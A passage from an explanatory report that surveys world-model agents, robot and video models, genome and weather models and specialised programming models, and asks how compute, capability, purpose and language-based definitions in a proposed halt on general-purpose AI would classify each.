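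Researchers also have not shown that training in these worlds can produce language or scientific ability. AdA never learned a human language, and SIMA 2's language ability came from Gemini. AlphaProof learned a great deal from its own attempts, but only after pre-training on code and mathematical text. *Reward Is Enough* concerns much richer environments than XLand, so these agents do not refute it, but they leave its largest claim untested.

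### A company built to test the idea

Investors have put a lot of money behind that claim. Silver left Google DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence, as Kahn (2026) reported in *Longtime Google DeepMind researcher David Silver leaves*. He had led reinforcement learning there and worked on AlphaGo and AlphaZero. By April 2026 the company had raised $1.1 billion at a valuation of $5.1 billion and had no commercial product, according to Exame's *Quem é David Silver, cientista por trás da startup bilionária* (2026). Its backers include Sovereign AI (2026), a British government fund.

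Silver calls the system he wants to build a "superlearner". In *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, two of his investors, Huang and Lin, say that it will discover all knowledge through its own experience, from motor skills to intellectual breakthroughs, with "No pre-training. No imitation." They expect it to learn endlessly in a world built to teach it. This is a far more ambitious version of what DeepMind attempted with AdA. One of the company's new cofounders, Wojciech Czarnecki (Kahn, 2026, *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*), is also credited by Bauer and colleagues with an early version of XLand's object-changing rules.

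The company plans to use large amounts of compute. It has chosen Google Cloud for its infrastructure and will use Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips, according to *AlphaGo’s David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud* (Stanciuc, 2026). Investment on this scale shows that well-informed people take the approach seriously, but it is not evidence that it works.

### How a halt would classify these agents

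As with AlphaProof, a test based on purpose gives opposite results for the product and the research programme. Playing video games is a narrow use, which the European guidelines leave out. But Bauer and colleagues wrote that they were working towards a "foundation model" for reinforcement learning that could adapt to a broad range of tasks. Ineffable Intelligence openly aims at superintelligence, so a regulator who considered its goals would almost certainly include it, even if its first agents only moved blocks.

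A data-breadth test is hard to apply to these agents because they generate their own data as they learn, so an inspector has no dataset to examine beforehand. The inspector would have to examine the simulated world instead, asking what skills it can teach, whether it contains language or computer code, and whether the developer can add to it during training. The number of tasks would be a misleading measure of breadth, since AdA's 25 billion tasks used only four shapes and three colours.

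The European language criterion would not cover an agent like AdA, whatever its size. It would probably cover SIMA 2, which can converse, provided that regulators counted the compute behind its Gemini backbone. Genie 3, which supplies a training environment, might be covered before the agent is, because the criterion also includes models that generate video from text.

A capability test would rate AdA as narrow and SIMA 2 as general. But its result can go out of date, particularly for an agent that never stops learning. Inspectors could find such an agent narrow in March, and by June it might have learned new tasks, with no new release to prompt another test. They would have to repeat their tests at regular intervals and whenever the developer expanded the agent's world.

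Compute limits avoid most of these difficulties, and those in the MIRI draft treaty would apply to a superlearner even though it has no pre-training stage. But the treaty's rules are written for training runs that end. Regulators would need to add up all the compute used since the agent began learning, as they would across DeepSeekMath's successive stages. With 1,000 H100 chips at 40% of full speed, an agent would reach the limit of 10^24 FLOP in about a month and would then have to stop learning, though it could continue to act.

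## Robot and video models: pi-0.5, V-JEPA 2 and Veo 3

SIMA 2 got its language and much of its common sense from Gemini, and many companies that build robot controllers take the same shortcut. They start with a vision-language model, a general-purpose model trained on pictures and text, and train it to move a robot. The result is called a vision-language-action model. Other researchers train on video or recordings of physical work instead, and some of them think this is a better route to general intelligence than language models. How much a halt would hold back robotics depends partly on which group is right.

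### How π0.5 turns an instruction into movement

Physical Intelligence, an American start-up, presented π0.5 (pi-0.5) in April 2025. It controls a two-armed robot on wheels that does household chores. Black, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *π0.5*, describe how they built it from PaliGemma, a small open vision-language model from Google. To this backbone of about two billion parameters they added an "action expert", a transformer with 300 million parameters that outputs motor commands. The robot works in a loop:

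1. The model receives images from the robot's cameras, the positions of its joints and an instruction such as "clean the bedroom".
2. The backbone writes a short subtask, such as "pick up pillow".
3. The action expert draws on the backbone's processing of the images and the subtask to generate 50 commands, enough for one second of movement. Each command is a list of 18 or 19 numbers for the arms, grippers, torso and wheels.
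4. The robot moves, and the model generates new commands from new images. It updates the subtask less often.

The action expert uses flow matching, a relative of the diffusion method behind image generators. During training, software mixes each correct command a with random noise ω:

mixture = τ × a + (1 − τ) × ω

where τ is a number between 0 and 1. The action expert learns to predict ω − a, the difference between the noise and the command. In use, it starts from pure noise and subtracts a tenth of the predicted difference ten times. If the right value for one joint is 0.8 and the noise is −0.4, the difference is −1.2, so each step raises the value by 0.12 until it reaches 0.8. This is faster than writing commands one token at a time. The developers did use tokens in the first stage of training, because the model learned more quickly that way, and added the action expert in the second.

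### Unfamiliar homes and the effect of web data

Black and colleagues had about 400 hours of recordings of wheeled robots doing chores in roughly 100 homes. These made up 2.4% of the examples in pi-0.5's first training stage. The rest came from sources such as robot arms fixed to surfaces in other homes, laboratory robots, and captioned pictures and questions from the web. In the second stage, the developers added examples in which people talked a robot through its chores step by step.

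Black and colleagues then tested π0.5 in three homes that were not in its training data. The robot had to put items in a drawer, clothes in a laundry basket and dishes in a sink, and it earned points for each step it completed. They report consistent success in all three homes on tasks that often took two to five minutes. But the robot failed to open drawers with unfamiliar handles, its own arm sometimes blocked its view of the spill it was supposed to wipe, and it sometimes opened and closed the same drawer several times.

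In tests in mock kitchens and bedrooms, pi-0.5's scores generally rose as its developers increased the number of homes it trained in from three to 104. With 104, it did about as well as a version trained in the test rooms.

Removing the web data made no statistically significant difference to how well the robot did whole chores. But without it, the robot was much worse at following instructions about kinds of objects that were missing from its robot data, such as a funnel or safety goggles. It was also worse at choosing subtasks. Removing the data from other robots hurt its performance on chores more. The web data seems to have helped mainly with recognising objects and deciding what to do, and the robot data with handling the objects.

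This experiment understates how much π0.5 depends on general-purpose AI, because every version still started from PaliGemma's weights, which contained what that model had learned from the web. The developers did not include a version of the same network trained from random weights, which they would have needed to measure the backbone's contribution.

GPT-4, a far more capable general model, was no substitute for robot training. When it chose the subtasks from a list of common ones, the robot did worse than in any other arrangement the researchers tried, including one with no separate subtask step. The full π0.5 outperformed even the arrangement in which a human expert chose the subtasks.

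Physical Intelligence's later model, π0.7, from April 2026, combines the four-billion-parameter version of Google's open Gemma 3 with an 860-million-parameter action expert, according to The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included*. The company's *π0.7* (2026) reports that the model matches versions fine-tuned for single tasks and shows the first signs of recombining its skills, for example by folding laundry with a robot for which it had no laundry data. The company credits its training recipe more than the architecture. But it had changed the backbone, the action expert and the recipe since π0.5, so the newer backbone may also have helped.

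### Learning from physical work and from experience

Generalist, another robotics company, is trying to get the same steady gains from physical data that language models got from text. Generalist's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* describes a model trained on 270,000 hours of recorded manual work, from peeling potatoes to threading bolts. The company found that its error on a new task, measured after fine-tuning, followed a power law:

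error = (D₀ / D)^α

where D is the amount of pre-training data, and D₀ and α are constants fitted to each set of tasks. If α were 0.1, ten times as much data would cut the error by about a fifth. Size mattered too. Models with one billion parameters soon stopped improving, while those with six or seven billion continued to learn.

GEN-1 followed in April 2026. Generalist trained it from scratch on more than half a million hours of recordings from people wearing cheap sensing devices, with no robot data in pre-training. It then fine-tuned the model on about an hour of robot data for each task.

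| Task | Success without pre-training | GEN-0 | GEN-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing robot vacuum cleaners | 2% | 50% | 99% |
| Folding boxes | 13% | 81% | 99% |
| Packing phones | 42% | 62% | 99% |

These are Generalist's own figures for tasks it chose to show, and it acknowledges that GEN-1 falls short of 99% on some others. "From scratch" suggests GEN-1 has no language backbone, although Generalist does not say so explicitly. If that is right, a robot model can become very reliable at manual work without inheriting anything from a language model.

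GEN-1 also learned from its own attempts through reinforcement learning. It folds a box in about 12 seconds, while GEN-0 and an early Physical Intelligence model took about 34, and it can work faster than the people who demonstrated the task. Imitation alone would not normally make a robot faster than its demonstrators, so practice probably helped, but Generalist also changed several other things and does not report the effect of each change. In March 2026, Physical Intelligence announced a method that speeds up precise tasks through reinforcement learning on a few hours of data. Both companies' results suggest that robots trained by imitation can improve further without vast amounts of practice.

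A later version, GEN-1.5, can attempt a new task after one demonstration lasting a few seconds, with no change to its weights. Generalist's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* describes the tasks as simple and short. The model succeeded 59% of the time on average across ten of them, according to IoT Tech News. AdA also adapted without changing its weights, but only in a simulation. GEN-1.5's result is some evidence that a specialised model can become more general, since a model trained on manual work acquired a general way of learning more of it, but it is not evidence of any ability beyond manual work.

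### V-JEPA 2: prediction without pictures

Researchers also train models on ordinary video, which shows how objects behave but not which commands would make a robot move them. *World Models* (2026), a survey, distinguishes models that generate future images from models that predict only what is relevant in those images. Meta's V-JEPA 2 is the second kind. Assran, Bardes and colleagues trained it on more than a million hours of internet video, with no text (*V-JEPA 2*, 2025).

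The model has an encoder, which turns each small patch of video into a list of numbers, and a predictor. Software hides some of the patches, and the predictor has to work out the encoder's description of them from the rest. Training minimises

| P(E(x)) − Ē(y) |

where x is the video with patches missing, y is the complete video, E is the encoder, P is the predictor, and the bars stand for the size of the difference at the hidden patches. Ē is a copy of the encoder that changes more slowly. Without this precaution, the encoder could give every video the same description, and the predictor would always be right without learning anything. Because the model never has to draw the missing patches, it can ignore details that nobody could predict, such as the position of each blade of grass, and concentrate on things like the path of a moving ball.

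To control a robot, the researchers froze the encoder and trained a new predictor with 300 million parameters on less than 62 hours of video of a robot arm. This predictor, V-JEPA 2-AC, estimates how a given movement will change the encoder's description of a scene. The user supplies a picture of the goal. Software samples 800 possible movements, selects those whose predicted results are closest to the goal, and samples again around them, for ten rounds. The arm makes the chosen movement, and the search starts again.

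Assran and colleagues tested the system in two laboratories that were not in the training data, running each task ten times in each laboratory. They compared it with Octo, an open robot model from 2024 that learns by imitation.

| Task | Octo | V-JEPA 2-AC |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 15% | 65% |
| Grasp a box | 0% | 25% |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 15% | 80% |
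| Pick up a box and place it | 10% | 65% |

One of the laboratories also tested Cosmos, a video generator adapted to predict the results of robot movements. It took four minutes to choose each movement, compared with 16 seconds for V-JEPA 2-AC, and failed every pick-and-place trial. Predicting results without generating pictures was a large advantage, at least for this job.

V-JEPA 2's tasks were much easier than π0.5's chores. For picking and placing, people supplied pictures of two intermediate stages as well as the final goal, so the model did not have to plan the sequence. The researchers tried several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked well. The model's predictions also become less accurate further into the future. The researchers did not compare it with π0.5 or any similar model, so the results do not show that learning from video alone beats starting from a strong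 vision-language backbone.

### What Veo 3 can do without training for it

Google's Veo 3 generates video from a written prompt and can also start from an image, so a user can give it a visual problem such as a maze. The user supplies a picture of the maze and asks for a video in which a red circle slides along the path to a green one. In *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners*, Wiedemer, Li and colleagues (2025) gave the model 62 kinds of such task and judged the results themselves. They then measured its performance on seven tasks more carefully. They say that nobody had trained Veo 3 for these tasks, though similar examples may well appear in the vast amount of web video such models learn from.

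| Task | Veo 3 | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Outlining the edges in a photograph | 0.77 out of 1 | 0.90 for the best specialised model |
| Separating the objects in a picture | 0.74 out of 1 | 0.73 for Nano Banana, Google's image editor |
| Counting animals by lining them up | up to 93% | about chance for Veo 2 |
| Solving a five-by-five maze | 78% | 14% for Veo 2 |

All the Veo 3 scores in the table count the best of ten attempts. If every maze were equally hard, a 14% success rate per attempt would be enough to solve 78% of them within ten attempts, because 1 − 0.86^10 ≈ 0.78. Anyone using the model would also need a way to recognise the right attempt. Scores also depended on how the prompt was worded. On a test of completing symmetrical patterns, the best prompt beat the worst by 40 percentage points for familiar shapes and 64 for random patterns.

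Veo 3 failed at some basic tasks. It could complete visual analogies based on changes in colour or size, but it did worse than random guessing on reflections and rotations. It also could not show how to fold laundry or plan how to move a sofa through a small door.

Some of Veo 3's results may also be due to a language model. Google's software uses one to rewrite each prompt before Veo 3 receives it, and Wiedemer and colleagues think it probably solved the Sudoku puzzles. They found that Gemini 2.5 Pro alone could not reliably solve the mazes, the symmetry problems or a robot-navigation task from the picture, so Veo 3 itself probably helped solve those. But Gemini did better than Veo 3 on small mazes when they gave it the mazes as text.

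Wiedemer and colleagues expect video models to become general-purpose models for vision, as language models did for text. Veo 3's improvement over Veo 2, released about half a year earlier, gives this some support. But this breadth is within one domain, like ESM3's range of protein tasks. They compare Veo 3 to a language model with only pre-training, and expect post-training with automatic checks to improve Veo 3.

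### LeCun's case against language models

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and a co-author of V-JEPA 2, has argued for years that language models will not lead to human-level intelligence. He thinks an intelligent system needs an internal model of how the world behaves, learned mostly by observation, because text leaves out most of what even a small child knows about physical objects. He also thinks the system should predict in an abstract space, because predicting every pixel wastes effort on irrelevant details. His argument supports models like V-JEPA 2 over video generators like Veo 3.

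V-JEPA 2's results give him some support. In one test, a model has to predict from video what a person cooking will do one second later. The right action was among V-JEPA 2's five best guesses 39.7% of the time, compared with 27.6% for the previous best system, which used a language model and had eight billion parameters. Even the smallest V-JEPA 2, with 300 million parameters, reached 32.7%. But the test covers only kitchens and a fixed list of actions, and accuracy falls when the model has to predict further ahead.

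The opposing view is that robot and video models owe their generality to language. This view fits with π0.5's trouble with unfamiliar objects when trained without web data, and with SIMA 2's ability to follow instructions in languages absent from its game data. V-JEPA 2 could answer questions about videos only after its developers connected it to a language model. They also suggest connecting its robot version to one, so that people can state goals in words instead of pictures.

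Much of this evidence is compatible with both views. A robot needs language to understand a spoken request, however it learns physics. GEN-1's results also suggest that a model can learn to handle objects from physical data alone, as LeCun would expect. A defender of language backbones could accept that and still doubt that such a model would ever reason about law or chemistry.

A better test would train three models of the same size on the same robot data, one starting from a language backbone, one from a model trained on video without text, and one from random weights. All three would then be tested on unfamiliar objects and rooms, and on problems unrelated to movement, presented as pictures so that no model needed words. If the video model's lead grew with scale and extended to the unrelated problems, LeCun's position would be much stronger. If the video model improved only at physical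 tasks until somebody added language, the opposing view would be much stronger. The Minecraft comparison was a small experiment of this kind, limited to one game. Agents that started from Dreamer 4's world model beat those that started from Gemma 3.

### If the backbones stopped improving

A halt would leave robot developers with the backbones they already had, but much of what limits π0.5 has other causes. Black and colleagues expect better data and training to reduce its mistakes, and they say it handles only simple instructions because of its training examples, not because of its backbone, PaliGemma. They also wanted to give it a longer memory. Physical Intelligence announced in March 2026 that it had done so, which allows tasks of more than ten minutes.

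Robot data could keep growing under a halt. Generalist was already collecting more than 10,000 hours a week in late 2025. Developers could also improve the action expert, the search for good movements and the use of experience. Much of this takes little compute. The 62 hours of video behind V-JEPA 2-AC contain about 890,000 frames of 256 patches each, or 2.3 × 10^8 patches. Counting six operations per parameter to train the predictor and two to run the frozen encoder, which has a billion parameters, one pass through the data takes

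[6 × (3 × 10^8) + 2 × 10^9] × (2.3 × 10^8) ≈ 9 × 10^17 FLOP

Even a thousand passes would need less than a tenth of the compute at which the MIRI draft treaty requires a report.

Robots would not get the improvements in broad knowledge and reasoning that come only from better general-purpose models. This would probably limit a robot that had to repair an unfamiliar machine from its manual more than one that folds boxes. Developers could reduce the loss by using the strongest existing models for planning, although GPT-4's poor results suggest that such models would first need some training on robot data.

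Robots may also depend less on frontier models than chatbots do, because robots have to react quickly, which is easier with a small backbone. Training a new backbone with four billion parameters on four trillion tokens would take about 9.6 × 10^22 FLOP. The draft treaty would allow that with approval if the developer used only listed methods. A halt that defined general-purpose models by their abilities might prohibit the same run.

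Models trained without a language backbone would not depend on this decision, but they can still need a lot of compute. Assran and colleagues' figures imply that pre-training the largest V-JEPA 2 model would take a single Nvidia A100 chip about seven years. If the chip ran at 40% of its full speed, that would be about 2.8 × 10^22 FLOP, enough to require approval under the draft treaty.

Specialised video models could also strengthen general-purpose ones directly. When Assran and colleagues connected V-JEPA 2's encoder to a language model, the combination achieved the best results among models of about eight billion parameters on several video-understanding tests. During a halt, a developer could train a better encoder as a specialised vision model and attach it to an existing language model. Attaching it requires some further training, but far less than building a new general-purpose model.

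### Which of these models a halt would cover

Veo 3 generates video from text, so it could meet the European criterion if its training used enough compute, even though it cannot operate anything. V-JEPA 2 does not meet the criterion because it generates neither text nor video. A controller like GEN-1 would not meet it either if it output only movements, no matter how large it became or how many kinds of work it learned.

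π0.5 is harder to classify. It writes its subtasks in words and can answer questions about pictures, so it generates language. As with SIMA 2, the answer may also depend on whether regulators count the backbone's training compute. A developer could try to avoid the definition by removing the text output and passing the subtask to the action expert as numbers, which would leave the robot's physical abilities largely intact.

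A purpose test would not settle the matter either. Physical Intelligence calls π0.7 a general-purpose model, and Generalist says it is building "physical AGI". If regulators accepted these descriptions, they would still have to decide whether being able to do every kind of manual work counts as the generality a halt is meant to prevent.

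## Genome and weather models trained from scratch

π0.5 and SIMA 2 owe much of their breadth to the general-purpose models their developers started from. The genome and weather models described here have no such backbone. Their developers start from random weights and train on DNA or on records of the atmosphere, so any general ability has to come from that data. These models are not always small. The largest version of Evo 2, a genome model, took about two-thirds as much compute to train as the language model DeepSeek-V3.

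### Predicting the next letter of DNA

DNA carries information in a sequence of four chemical units, written A, C, G and T. Evo 2, which the American non-profit Arc Institute and its partners released in February 2025, learns to predict the next letter from the ones before it, as a language model predicts the next token. Brixi, Durrant and colleagues describe the training data in *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*. It contains more than 8.8 trillion letters from bacteria, plants, animals and other organisms. They left out viruses that infect humans and other complex organisms as a safety measure.

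Many genomes contain long repetitive stretches, and the model did better on later tasks when these counted for less in training. The training algorithm minimises

L = −(1/Z) × Σ wₜ log p(xₜ | earlier letters)

where p is the probability the model gives to the correct letter xₜ, wₜ is 0.1 in repetitive stretches and 1 elsewhere, and Z is the sum of the weights.

The DNA that controls a gene can lie far from it, so the model has to process long sequences at once. Its developers began training with 1,024 letters at a time, moved to 8,192, and then extended the length in stages to a million. The finished model could find a particular 100-letter sequence hidden among a million random letters.

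The rule of thumb for language models gives the training compute of the largest version:

6 × (4.03 × 10^10) × (9.3 × 10^12) ≈ 2.25 × 10^24 FLOP

This leaves out the extra work that long sequences require, so the true figure is probably somewhat higher. Under the MIRI draft treaty, the models in the Evo series would fall into three different categories:

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Training FLOP | MIRI draft treaty |
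|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evo 1 | 7 billion | 300 billion | 1.26 × 10^22 | Approval needed |
| Evo 2, smallest | 1.1 billion | 1 trillion | 6.6 × 10^21 | No report needed |
| Evo 2, middle | 6.5 billion | 2.4 trillion | 9.4 × 10^22 | Approval needed |
| Evo 2, largest | 40.3 billion | 9.3 trillion | 2.25 × 10^24 | Prohibited unless exempted |

The series went from just above the reporting threshold to more than twice the upper limit in one generation. The European guidelines would probably exclude all four models, because none generates language.

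### What Evo 2 can do

Evo 2 can estimate whether a mutation is harmful without any training on medical records. A user compares the probabilities the model gives to the two versions of a sequence:

score = log p(mutated) − log p(normal)

A score of −2.3 means that the model assigns the mutated sequence about a tenth of the probability it assigns the original. Harmful mutations tend to disappear during evolution, so mutations that produce unlikely sequences are more often harmful.

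Brixi and colleagues tested Evo 2 on a database of human mutations with known effects. For single-letter changes in the parts of genes that code for proteins, the two larger Evo 2 models came fourth and fifth, behind more specialised models. They did better than the other models on insertions and deletions, and on mutations outside those regions. The researchers also trained a small classifier on the large model's internal representations of BRCA1, a gene linked to breast cancer. Given one harmful and one harmless single-letter mutation, the classifier ranked the harmful one higher about 95% of the time.

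Evo 2 can also write DNA. Arc Institute's *Evo 2*, an update from 2026, reports that researchers fine-tuned the model on thousands of genomes of viruses that infect bacteria. Of the 285 designs they tested, 16 produced viruses that multiplied and attacked the intended bacteria. In another experiment, researchers generated sequences with Evo 2 and used two other models to select those likely to make chosen stretches of DNA accessible inside a cell. The accessibility patterns measured in mouse cells closely matched the designs. In a harder test, the DNA had to be accessible to different degrees in two types of human cell, and only four of 24 designs succeeded.

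According to Arc Institute, a study by Breslow and colleagues found that Evo 2 can make predictions from examples in its prompt, and does so better than similarly sized language models from Alibaba's Qwen3 series. This result is more relevant to growth into generality than the breadth within biology described above. Researchers had often attributed the ability to learn from examples in a prompt to special properties of human language. AdA also learned to adapt to new tasks with its weights fixed, so language does not seem to be necessary.

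This is a general skill, but Evo 2 can use it only on problems written as sequences of the letters it was trained on, and it has no knowledge of law or history. A larger Evo 2 would not gain that knowledge from DNA. However, its developers could train it on English text without redesigning the network, because it takes in each DNA letter as one byte, the same unit computers use to store English text. Inspectors could not detect the change from the network's design or the project's name.

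### A network for very long sequences

An ordinary transformer compares every token with every earlier one, which becomes very expensive for a million letters. Evo 2 uses StripedHyena 2, a design that replaces most of this attention with convolutions. A convolution combines each position with earlier ones according to a fixed pattern of weights called a filter. In simplified form, the output at position t is

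yₜ = qₜ × Σⱼ hⱼ × kₜ₋ⱼ × vₜ₋ⱼ

where h is the filter and q, k and v are numbers calculated from the sequence. The filter depends only on how far apart two positions are, while q and k let the network strengthen or suppress particular content.

*Systems and Algorithms for Convolutional Multi-Hybrid Language Models at Scale* (Ku, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) describes a network that uses filters of three lengths. In a sequence of a million letters, a filter with seven weights needs about seven million multiplications for each number that the network stores per letter, and one with 128 weights needs about 128 million. The third type of filter covers the whole sequence, and the fast Fourier transform, a mathematical shortcut, reduces the computation it needs. Full attention over the same sequence would need about 500 billion comparisons. The network keeps a few attention layers because they are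 good at retrieving a specific item from far back in the sequence.

Ku and colleagues trained networks with seven billion parameters on 400 billion letters of DNA and measured their perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely options for each letter. Random guessing would give 4. A network that used only attention reached 3.09, and the best mixture of filters reached 2.83. According to Brixi and colleagues, the new design also trained about 1.3 times as fast as a transformer on sequences of 16,000 letters and about 3 times as fast on sequences of a million.

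### From text to DNA and back

The method came from language modelling. *Hyena Hierarchy* (2023) introduced this type of convolution and reported that, in small experiments on text, it matched the quality of a GPT-style model with 20% less compute. Several of the same researchers then applied it to the human genome in HyenaDNA, one of the long-sequence models described in the review *Transformer models in genomics*.

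The StripedHyena design turned out to suit DNA well. Before building Arc Institute's first Evo model, its developers trained more than 300 small models and found that transformers improved less with scale than some alternatives when they processed DNA one letter at a time. They concluded that the leading design for language does not necessarily transfer to DNA. A design that works well on DNA may not transfer to language either, because language models usually process text in chunks of several letters, which removes some of the fine detail that convolutions handle well. Ku and colleagues trained only on DNA, so their results don't show whether StripedHyena 2 would improve a language model.

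A similar design has nevertheless appeared in language models. In 2025 Liquid AI, one of the organisations behind StripedHyena 2, released LFM2, a family of small language models that combine short convolutions with a few attention layers. The method appears to have transferred from genome models, but this is weak evidence that genome research was needed, since some of the same people had already developed Hyena for text. It does show how easily a method could move between fields. Evo 2's contributors also included Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI.

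Developers of large language models also want to process long inputs with less computation. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports a test from September 2026 in which the delay before GPT-5.6 began to answer grew with the square of the prompt's length, while the delay for two Claude 5 models grew almost in proportion to the length. Doubling a long prompt would therefore roughly quadruple the delay for GPT-5.6 and double it for the Claude models. Several ways of limiting attention would have this effect, so the delay is not enough to identify which design the Claude models use.

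If the 1.3-fold speedup carried over to text and reduced compute by the same factor, it would equal about three months of algorithmic progress at a threefold improvement per year. The benefit would be larger for models that process whole books or large collections of code.

### GraphCast and its successors

Traditional weather forecasts come from supercomputers that solve equations for the physics of the atmosphere. DeepMind's GraphCast instead learns from decades of past weather. *Performance Evaluation of GraphCast for Medium-Range Weather Forecasting over Brazil* (2026) explains the main steps:

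1. The model receives the state of the atmosphere now and six hours earlier, on a grid of latitude and longitude.
2. An encoder transfers this information to a mesh that covers the globe more evenly, because grid points crowd together near the poles.
3. Neighbouring points on the mesh exchange information several times. Short connections carry local effects and long ones carry distant effects.
4. A decoder converts the result back into a forecast for six hours ahead.
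5. The model takes its own forecast as input and repeats the process, so a ten-day forecast needs 40 rounds.

In the third step, each point updates its state roughly as follows:

new state of i = f(state of i, Σ g(state of i, state of j))

where the sum runs over the points j connected to i, and f and g are small neural networks. The same f and g serve every point on the mesh, since air obeys the same physics everywhere.

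*GraphCast* (2022) reports that its model significantly outperformed the most accurate single-forecast physical system on 90% of 1,380 measures and produced a ten-day forecast in under a minute. But it still depends on physical models, because it was trained on reanalysis data, in which meteorologists use a physical simulation to fill gaps in old observations.

Training a model to reduce the squared error of a single forecast rewards blurred forecasts when the future is uncertain. Suppose a storm will drop 10 millimetres of rain on one of two towns, with equal probability. Forecasting 5 millimetres for both gives a total squared error of 50. Picking one town gives an error of 0 or 200, which averages 100. Training therefore favours forecasting 5 millimetres for both towns, even though neither will get that amount.

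GenCast, also from Google DeepMind, avoids this by using diffusion to generate many separate forecasts, so users can see how likely each outcome is. The company's WeatherNext 2 also produces a range of forecasts. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) runs a learned system, AIFS, alongside its physical model. Microsoft's Aurora covers more tasks because its developers pre-trained it on several kinds of atmospheric data, then fine-tuned it to predict air pollution, ocean waves and tropical cyclone paths. Like ESM3, Aurora is broad within its domain, but nothing in that training would teach it to write or reason about other subjects.

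Weather researchers borrowed diffusion from image generation, and both Aurora and AIFS use forms of the transformer. Methods from weather models seem more likely to transfer to world models than to language models, since a mesh fitted to the globe has no obvious use in processing text. A weather model is close to a world model without actions, and both take their own predictions as input, so small errors can grow. A training method that kept forecasts stable over 40 rounds might also help a simulated world stay consistent for longer. Better simulated worlds could provide more useful training for agents like SIMA 2.

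The drafters of a halt would need a different way to count compute for these models. The rule of thumb for language models doesn't work for GraphCast, because the network applies the same parameters at every point on the mesh. Inspectors could instead estimate an upper limit on compute from the chips used and how long they ran. Developers can also calculate the number of operations from the network's dimensions, as *AERIS* (2025) does for a weather model trained on the US supercomputer Aurora, which is unrelated to Microsoft's Aurora model.

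### How fast biological training is growing

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, estimates growth from the four largest models in each biological category at any given time. The ranges show how uncertain its estimates are:

| Type of model | Growth in training compute per year | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Protein and DNA language models, since 2021 | 3.7 times | 2.0 to 6.0 |
| Specialised protein models such as AlphaFold, since 2022 | 2.2 times | 1.1 to 7.4 |
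| Leading general language models, since 2020 | 5 times | 4 to 6 |

Villalobos and Atanasov expanded Epoch's dataset in 2025 and found that growth in biology had been faster between 2017 and 2021. The later figures depend on how many models the analysis includes. The estimate for protein and DNA language models falls to 2.7 times a year when the analysis uses the ten largest models instead of the four largest, and the range then includes no growth.

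At 3.7 times a year, the largest biological runs would grow from the draft treaty's reporting threshold to its ban in

ln(100) / ln(3.7) ≈ 3.5 years

The range in the table gives about two and a half to six and a half years. The treaty might therefore affect only a few biological projects at first, but its exemptions would matter more as the field grew. Epoch's biological figures do not cover weather models, which may have grown at a different rate.

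### Whether different models learn the same thing

The Platonic Representation Hypothesis, proposed by Minyoung Huh and colleagues in 2024, could make it seem likely that even models trained on narrow data will grow into general ones. They suggested that as models improve, their representations (the lists of numbers they compute from inputs) become more alike, even if some models train on text and others on images. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) explains the idea by treating pictures, words and brain activity as different projections of the same underlying reality. If the hypothesis is right, a powerful genome model and a powerful language model might be converging on the same representation of the world.

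The original study compared models on 1,024 pairs of images and captions. For each pair, the researchers found the k images that an image model places closest to the image, and the k captions that a language model places closest to the caption. They then calculated

alignment = average of (neighbours in both lists / k)

If k is 10 and the two lists for a picture of a dog share three pairs, that picture scores 0.3. Random lists would score about 0.01.

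*Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (2025) extends the idea to science. It compares 59 models of molecules, materials and proteins, which take inputs as different as text strings and the positions of atoms, and finds that their representations are significantly aligned. This is some evidence that models can learn common features of matter from different descriptions of it. However, all the inputs describe matter, so the result is little evidence about subjects such as history or politics.

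Critics in 2026 questioned how much the models share. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger and colleagues (2026) corrected the scores for similarity that arises by chance, which can be higher in larger models. They shuffled the data so that the inputs no longer matched, then measured how much similarity remained. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) summarises their finding that most of the apparent growth in overall similarity disappeared after the correction. Larger models still agreed more about which items were close neighbours, but not about how far apart those neighbours were.

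Even the agreement about neighbours may be coarse. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) found in *Back into Plato's Cave* that it collapses as the number of images and captions grows, unless k, the number of neighbours compared, grows too. In a small collection, the nearest neighbours of a dog picture may be the other dogs, but in a much larger one they might be dogs of the same breed in the same pose, and there the image and language models disagree. Neither stronger language models nor more detailed captions fixed this.

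*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects that similarity scores alone cannot establish what a representation is about, and suggests testing how models use their representations in tasks. That is also the right test for a halt, because a halt is concerned with what a model can do. Two models might arrange a thousand proteins in the same way even though only one can explain in words what the proteins do. Evo 2's representations contained enough information to sort BRCA1 mutations very accurately, but researchers still had to train a separate classifier to use it. Similarity scores also cover only inputs that both models can process in some form, so they cannot show that a genome model understands a contract.

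Convergence could matter more to developers who want to combine models. If a genome model and a language model represented proteins in similar ways, a little training might be enough to join them, much as V-JEPA 2's developers joined its encoder to a language model. The combined model could answer questions about DNA in ordinary language and perhaps plan experiments, although that ability would come largely from the language model.

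## Specialists against generalists: o1-ioi, BloombergGPT and narrow pre-training

Evo 2 and GraphCast work with data that language models rarely handle. Where the data is text or code, specialised models compete directly with general ones, which have often overtaken them. The best-known examples come from years when general models kept improving. A halt would prevent that improvement, so these examples are weaker evidence against the value of specialised work during one.

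### A hand-built strategy for programming contests

OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) compares a general reasoning model, a specialist built from it, and a later general model. The main test was the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, which had six programming problems worth a total of 600 points. Contestants can submit up to 50 programs per problem. Each problem has several subtasks, and contestants keep their best score on each subtask.

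The specialist, o1-ioi, began as o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. The company continued o1's reinforcement learning on difficult programming problems, then added a strategy that its researchers had designed by hand:

1. The researchers split each problem into its subtasks, and the model wrote 10,000 programs for each one.
2. The model wrote more programs to generate 256 random test inputs, and others to check that these inputs obeyed the problem's rules.
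3. Software ran the candidates on the test inputs and grouped those that always gave the same outputs. Such programs are probably all right or all wrong, so submitting several from one group would waste attempts.
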